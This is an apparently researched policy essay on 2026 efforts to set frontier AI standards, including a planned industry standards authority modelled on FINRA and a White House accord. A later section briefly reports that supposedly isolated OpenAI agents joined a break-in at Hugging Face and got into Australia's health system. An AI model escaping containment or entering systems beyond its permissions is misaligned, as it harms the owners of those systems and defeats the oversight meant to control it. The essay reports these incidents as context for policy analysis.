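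The United States began its own standards project on frontier AI in June 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework for managing risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, from development onwards. The project's committee belongs to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits. ANSI (2025) announces each US project's start, call for comments and final approval in its weekly bulletin.

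Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, supported the project and said the standard would help risk management keep pace with the technology. Keeping pace will be difficult. If the project takes as long as an ISO standard, it will finish between December 2027 and June 2029. Even the earlier date means 18 months of work, 13 times as long as the six-week delay that Amodei considered substantial.

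### What it costs to take part

Anyone can join INCITS by signing an agreement and paying a fee, and a small firm has the same vote as a large company or a government body, according to INCITS's *Where IT all begins*. The fee is probably a small part of what participation requires. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the work. A newcomer who joined one of the fastest ISO projects on its first day would reach that point just as the project was ending.

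Another interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Five hours a week for three years is 780 hours, a sixteenth of what the company's expert would spend. At $75 an hour, those 780 hours would cost a charity $58,500 for one standard, before fees and travel.

According to the interviews, civil society, small and medium-sized firms, and people from the global South are underrepresented in AI standards work. Some interviewees were more positive about the range of countries and industries involved, and one called AI the most diverse standards work they had taken part in.

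Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees to cover many points of view, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of seats each group holds. They also focused on fairness in language models, where countries disagree about values as well as evidence. One interviewee said that a common American test for discrimination in hiring would be illegal in the UK. Countries may find it easier to agree that a model should not help someone make a virus, but the imbalance in time and money would affect a committee on biological risks just as much.

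Some frontier developers also used to stay away from formal standards work. Interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent because it had no tradition of taking part and its products could function without the standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* now lists SC 42 among the bodies in which the company participates. OpenAI's participation should make the standards more practical, but it also adds another well-funded company to the committee.

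Simply inviting more people can make agreement harder. Some interviewees said that newcomers who could attend only occasionally reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. ISO and IEC can work faster by adopting a text that another organisation has already written, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that the lighter scrutiny this involves makes capture more likely.

### From a standard to a test

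A formal standard might require a developer to protect its model against theft without explaining what evidence would satisfy an assessor. The Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026, and the new foundation plans to fill this gap (Linux Foundation, 2026). It will publish one layer of specifications with requirements and guidance, and another with the criteria and methods that assessors need. For theft, the specifications might specify which access records to inspect and what kind of attempted break-in the security has to withstand.

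Appia also wants companies to reuse evidence. Suppose ten software firms build products on the same model, and a proper assessment of the model costs $200,000. If each firm commissioned its own, they would spend $2 million in total. If they shared the evidence, one assessment could serve all ten, and each firm would need to check only what it had added. But if the assessor missed a fault in the model, all ten firms' products would have it.

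Appia's 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as customers such as Siemens and Mastercard. They also include firms that would profit from more checking, such as Nemko, a testing and certification company, and Armilla AI, which expects credible evidence to make AI easier to insure. Wansley argued that such private interests can help defend a public rule. An insurer has a particularly good reason to want honest tests because it pays when an insured system fails, but this applies only to the harms its policies cover.

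None of Appia's initial members is a public-interest group, though this could change because Appia invites others to contribute and join. Large customers could give Appia some of the influence that Home Depot gave the Forest Stewardship Council if they refused to buy models without an assessment. But they are likely to care most about faults that disrupt their own business, such as a model leaking a bank's customer data, and less about harm to others, such as a model helping someone attack a hospital.

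Appia has also left open how assessors will get their work. If developers choose and pay them, as forest owners do with theirs, clear criteria will make a lenient assessment easier to spot but won't remove the temptation to offer one.

### Who should write the details

The best argument for these bodies is that they prepare material that a law can later use. Developers know things about their models that no legislature does, and they are more willing to discuss weaknesses in private. The EU code could build on the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered the EU guidance for the same purpose. Without such documents, the EU would have started with very little.

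A law that adopts industry's text may also adopt industry's level of ambition. The Forum describes its brief on biological risks as reflecting an emerging industry consensus about when a model needs stronger safeguards. A consensus among six careful companies may be sensible, but it is also one that all six can accept. None of these bodies has published a case of making a member accept a costly measure that the member opposed.

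Taking part gives developers benefits such as warnings about attacks, a better reputation and evidence they can show to customers. The other conditions for a demanding standard are mostly missing. Coverage is patchy, no independent body routinely checks whether members follow the guidance, and a company that ignores it loses little. Public-interest groups have seats in some of these bodies but little leverage. Regulation puts some pressure on developers in Europe and much less in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body of their own, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

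Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal committees write general procedures for well-understood problems, while faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, write the detailed tests. This division is probably the only way to keep the tests up to date. The Forum published six briefs in the first seven months of 2026. ISO needs more than twice that long for its quickest standard.

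But the details largely determine how strict a standard is. Suppose a formal standard requires extra safeguards for any model that does well on a virology test, and an industry group decides what counts as doing well. On a 322-question test, a 40% threshold would trigger the safeguards at 129 correct answers, and an 80% threshold would trigger them at 258. The charity that spent three years on the formal standard would have had no say in which threshold the group chose.

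Government institutes could represent the public in the technical work, and their experts can argue with developers as equals. However, Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak links with the formal committees. Public-interest groups could also take part if someone paid them, and Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the global South. Three full-time experts at $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, a fifth of the Forum's 2025 revenue. The experts would still need votes, or a regulator prepared to act on their objections, to change a text that developers wanted to keep.

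## The planned US standards authority and the White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have based their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its own members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted a federal supervisor too, but the White House has not given them one. In September 2026 it signed an accord with six companies that leaves each to police itself.

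### How brokers police themselves

A firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to FINRA and pay its fees. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's rules bind members with the force of law. The SEC must approve a new rule before it takes effect, and it can also rewrite existing rules, though it rarely does. FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring disciplinary cases, which can end in a fine, a suspension or expulsion. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion can put a firm out of business. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

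FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a significant business relationship with a member firm. If one public governor sided with the industry, the board would split 11–11, and if two did, the industry side would have a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* mentions a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' interests change and gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities.

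FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had a more serious conflict of interest, because it owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again paid dealers at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one-eighth of a dollar.

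In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its dealers. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years, separated its regulatory staff from the market, and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. Two outside researchers had found the problem, but the SEC, as the public supervisor, had to force the reforms.

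FINRA's later record is mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The study doesn't show that a government agency would have done better. FINRA publishes the disciplinary records that made the research possible, whereas the nuclear operators' institute keeps its grades secret.

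Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers even with the SEC's backing. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) relays the group's warning that a similar body for AI, with no agency backing it, would be weaker than FINRA.

### Three proposals and a federal freeze

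AI companies became more interested in having a regulator after the US government started blocking their releases. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials because it could break into computer systems. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* describes how their concerns came to outweigh those of White House advisers who opposed any AI regulation. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze access to Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted.

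AI was also on the agenda at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where President Trump and other leaders had a working lunch on 17 June with technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. By mid-July, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three plans.

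| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would decide | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | A US-led international forum |
| Main power | Block a release, from the first day | Voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of sale | Certify countries and companies, and limit access for those that fail |

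Hassabis set out his plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would give the new body access to each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test the model for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Independent members would hold most of the board seats. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

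A 30-day review is longer than the freeze Anthropic went through, but a company can plan for a review and prepare the rest of its launch in the meantime. Stove makers gained something similar from a single national rule. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea.

### How the plan lost its supervisor

The White House was already considering something similar. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

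Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The fullest public account of what followed is *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. According to that summary, White House staff had drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government got further involved.

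Requiring consensus gives the most power to the companies that least want a standard, as Manzini's "toughest firm principle" predicts. Here, two hostile firms could block any agreement by continuing to object. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead without them.

The three companies had been discussing a joint body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. By the end of the month the planned body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards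 Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

The working group was also divided over whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. A second tester could find faults that CAISI misses. It could also give the government an excuse not to fund CAISI properly, and the public would then depend on tests that developers had paid for.

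The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported a launch in October, but no better source confirmed it, and in early December the authority still appeared to be a plan.

### What six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) is 308 words long. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign it.

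The companies committed to four layers of control, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December they agreed with a government task force on dates for putting the controls in place, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
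| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor may start work before the company has settled what its controls must achieve. Each company chooses its own auditor, as forest owners do, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

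Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Trump called it "morally binding". The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. He ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how that supervision works, but his task force can't fine a company for missing a deadline.

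The accord adds little to what the leading developers were already doing. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which is more specific than anything in the accord. The accord may be a bigger change for companies that had promised less. It also marks a change for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI.

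### Who represents the public?

No public-interest group signed the accord. As reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House's account of the December meeting mentions only companies and officials. The independent directors on each board committee will be some check on managers, but directors normally owe their duties to the company, not to outsiders a model might harm.

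The planned authority might include people whom safety campaigners trust. The working group has considered Beth Barnes, who founded the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as scientific advisers, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Such advisers could catch a badly designed test, but there is no sign that they would have a vote. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which would make it harder to present him as independent of the developers.

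The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores concerns such as jobs and privacy. This is a fair warning about public support, but a body that tried to set standards for AI's whole effect on society would take much longer to agree on anything and would need staff with very different skills.

### How strong is the threat of a law?

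METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Meta later disclosed a testing incident of its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done.

These incidents seem to have influenced the accord. Its first layer covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely matches what had just happened. Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. The push for standards began before the break-in, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published regulatory frameworks in June, when Mythos and the export controls were the main concerns.

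Trump responded to public pressure by promising not to regulate. On the day he signed the accord, he said he would "never stifle" AI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, so some threat of regulation remains.

The accord could also weaken that threat. Suppose a licensing law would cost a developer $500 million a year and has a 30% chance of passing. The developer would then spend up to $150 million a year on voluntary measures that prevented it. If the accord persuades enough legislators that companies are handling the problem, and the chance falls to 10%, the developer would spend at most $50 million a year. Maxwell and colleagues predicted this kind of early concession, which costs companies least when they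 can offer things they already do.

Congress was considering several AI bills in late 2026 but had not created a regulator by early December. Ramzanali and Lenhart say the ideas under discussion include mandatory testing before release, support for independent evaluators and a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA.

State laws put firmer pressure on developers because some have already passed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California will soon designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks. This would address a weakness of the accord by preventing companies from simply picking the most lenient auditor they could find.

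Companies would like a single federal rule to replace these laws, so the public side can demand a lot in exchange for preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies to fight state laws, but only Congress or the courts could override them. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would also have let companies pay their own evaluators and made it very hard for the government to block a model. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. If Congress passed a similar bill, developers would escape the strongest existing rules without accepting an equally demanding federal standard.

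Developers also face pressure from other regulators and governments. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and Australia is planning tougher rules after OpenAI's agents got into its health system. Developers that sell worldwide can't ignore these governments, but each government mainly controls its own market, and the EU has not yet fined anyone.

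The accord and the planned authority have few of the features that made other standards work. Developers would benefit from a recognised test because it would make another sudden freeze less likely. The accord covers most of the leading American developers but no Chinese ones. Outside auditors will check the controls, but the companies choose the auditors, and a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment at most. Public-interest groups have no formal power in either arrangement. Washington's threat to regulate is real but erratic, since the administration froze one company's models in June and then promised in September not to interfere.

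### Who should govern the authority, and who should pay?

Thomas, a law graduate who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, thinks the composition of the board may be the most important choice. He would give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry, and have member companies elect their governors jointly instead of appointing one each, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that hurt its competitors. A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones already on the board. The first independent governors can't be chosen that way, so he suggests that Congress or a committee including civil-society representatives select them.

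Requiring both groups' approval should produce governors the industry respects, but it also lets the industry reject a fierce critic. FINRA's history suggests that the public side needs people who will look for patterns the members would prefer to ignore.

Funding is the other way industry could capture the authority. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 100 would cost $100 million, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It wants only neutral sources to fund defining what counts as safe, and industry to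 pay for shared testing equipment.

Thomas would instead put a levy on companies that sell computing power. They would pass it on to all their customers, including those running foreign models on American servers. On $100 billion of sales, a levy of 0.1% would raise the whole $100 million. If Congress set limits on the rate, no developer could threaten to stop paying after a harsh finding. The three companies behind the planned authority could make that threat if they financed it through voluntary contributions.

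Even a well-funded body might do very little. Thomas expects that without pressure it would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop, much as the standard for wood stoves went out of date once the EPA had no deadline. He therefore wants the supervisor to be able to request a rule by a set date and write its own if the body's response is inadequate. He also argues that members will want the body to enforce its rules against their rivals. That is plausible when a rule burdens some companies more than others, but Nasdaq's dealers were also rivals, and they all gained from wide spreads. Developers might likewise all prefer a short safety test to a long one.

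A standards body needs access to models as much as it needs money. At present, companies decide which models outsiders can test and make them sign a confidentiality agreement for each release, so a body that depends on their permission may never see the model it most needs to test. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its test results would be national security secrets.

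### Competitors who agree to slow down

Competing companies can often agree on how to test a product without breaking American antitrust law. Agreeing to delay their products is legally riskier, because customers may have to wait longer for improvements than they would under competition. Amodei has called on developers to slow down together but acknowledged that this might be illegal unless the government issued a "narrow waiver". A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

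Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that these meetings could be the most important part of the accord if they work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. Their protection would be limited, though, because the accord has no legal force. Federal officials could decide not to sue, but private parties can still bring antitrust cases. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, and AI Central reports that he has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

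Thomas describes a faster route than a new statute. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. That would let companies share test results and perhaps coordinate a pause. But the exemption would be dangerous if it also covered agreements about prices or customers, so the companies would need officials who could tell a safety measure from a commercial one.

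### Can a private body make law?

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can give government power to a private organisation. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a self-regulatory organisation's rules can bind firms only if a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which the law professor Kevin Frazier asks whether an AI version of FINRA could meet these limits. He thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models, which is the main reason to involve a private body.

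A purely voluntary authority avoids the constitutional problem because its members have agreed to its rules. But it can't bind a company that refuses to join, so it lacks the compulsory membership that FINRA depends on.

Adding a public supervisor exposes the system to political pressure. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a supervisor might relax the rules for a favoured company or punish one that had annoyed the White House. Thomas would shield the private board from the president's removal power, limit the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules, and let courts review disputes. These protections would need a statute. Thomas would expand CAISI into the supervisor. It has experts who test models, but it is part of a standards institute with no regulatory powers.

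### Developers left outside

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would probably fall outside the authority's first round of evaluations. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The three founders would then have written the tests that their competitors had to pass. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them.

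AI Central raises a similar objection to the accord, since the signatories already have the audit teams and board committees that smaller companies would have to build if Congress made the four layers law. A high threshold would address much of this objection. Thomas would start with models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a company that can afford to train such a model can afford an auditor. But he would leave the threshold to the supervisor, because incumbents could otherwise change it to suit themselves. The planned authority has no supervisor and intends to decide for itself which models need evaluation.

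Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a national regulator but signed the accord, calling it "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. The difference is that the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, whereas a joint authority would let Meta's competitors help decide when its models are safe enough. That is a legitimate worry, but it is a better reason to demand independent governors than to reject common standards, because a weak model from one company can hurt people who never chose to use it.

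Foreign developers are harder to reach. Hassabis wants the rules to apply to every frontier model sold in the United States, including foreign ones. Thomas would stop cloud companies from offering a foreign model until it had passed the same tests, but would not let foreign companies vote on the rules. He would require an American company deploying a model that anyone can download to either pay for testing or choose a model from a public register. He concedes that a determined individual could still get around these controls. They would work better for businesses, which account for most of the use and much of the risk.

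### The case for a public agency

David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that people who point to FINRA overlook that it enforces nearly a century of securities law and that the SEC must approve its work. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, likewise sees only a narrow role for self-regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and deal with privacy and competition among technology companies.

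*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an article in Common Dreams, calls for Congress to set up licensing, independent testing and liability before Anthropic sells shares to the public, and gives a financial reason to hurry. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. The company must therefore pay roughly $41 billion a year whether or not it releases another model, so a long pause would become harder to afford even if its own safety staff recommended one.

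Thomas argues for a self-regulatory organisation on the basis of what Congress is likely to pass. Congress could also make an agency work by letting it pay $1 million salaries, raise money from industry and write rules quickly, but he doubts that it would, because it has never given a direct regulator all of these powers. His argument gives little support to the authority the three companies are planning, since his version also needs a statute and a capable public supervisor.

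Some of this could begin without Congress. Thomas suggests that the companies submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and that the government then buy AI only from developers that comply. A developer that did not comply would lose federal contracts, a more definite penalty than anything in the accord. But that penalty would matter much less to a company that sells mostly to private customers, and a later president could drop the requirement.
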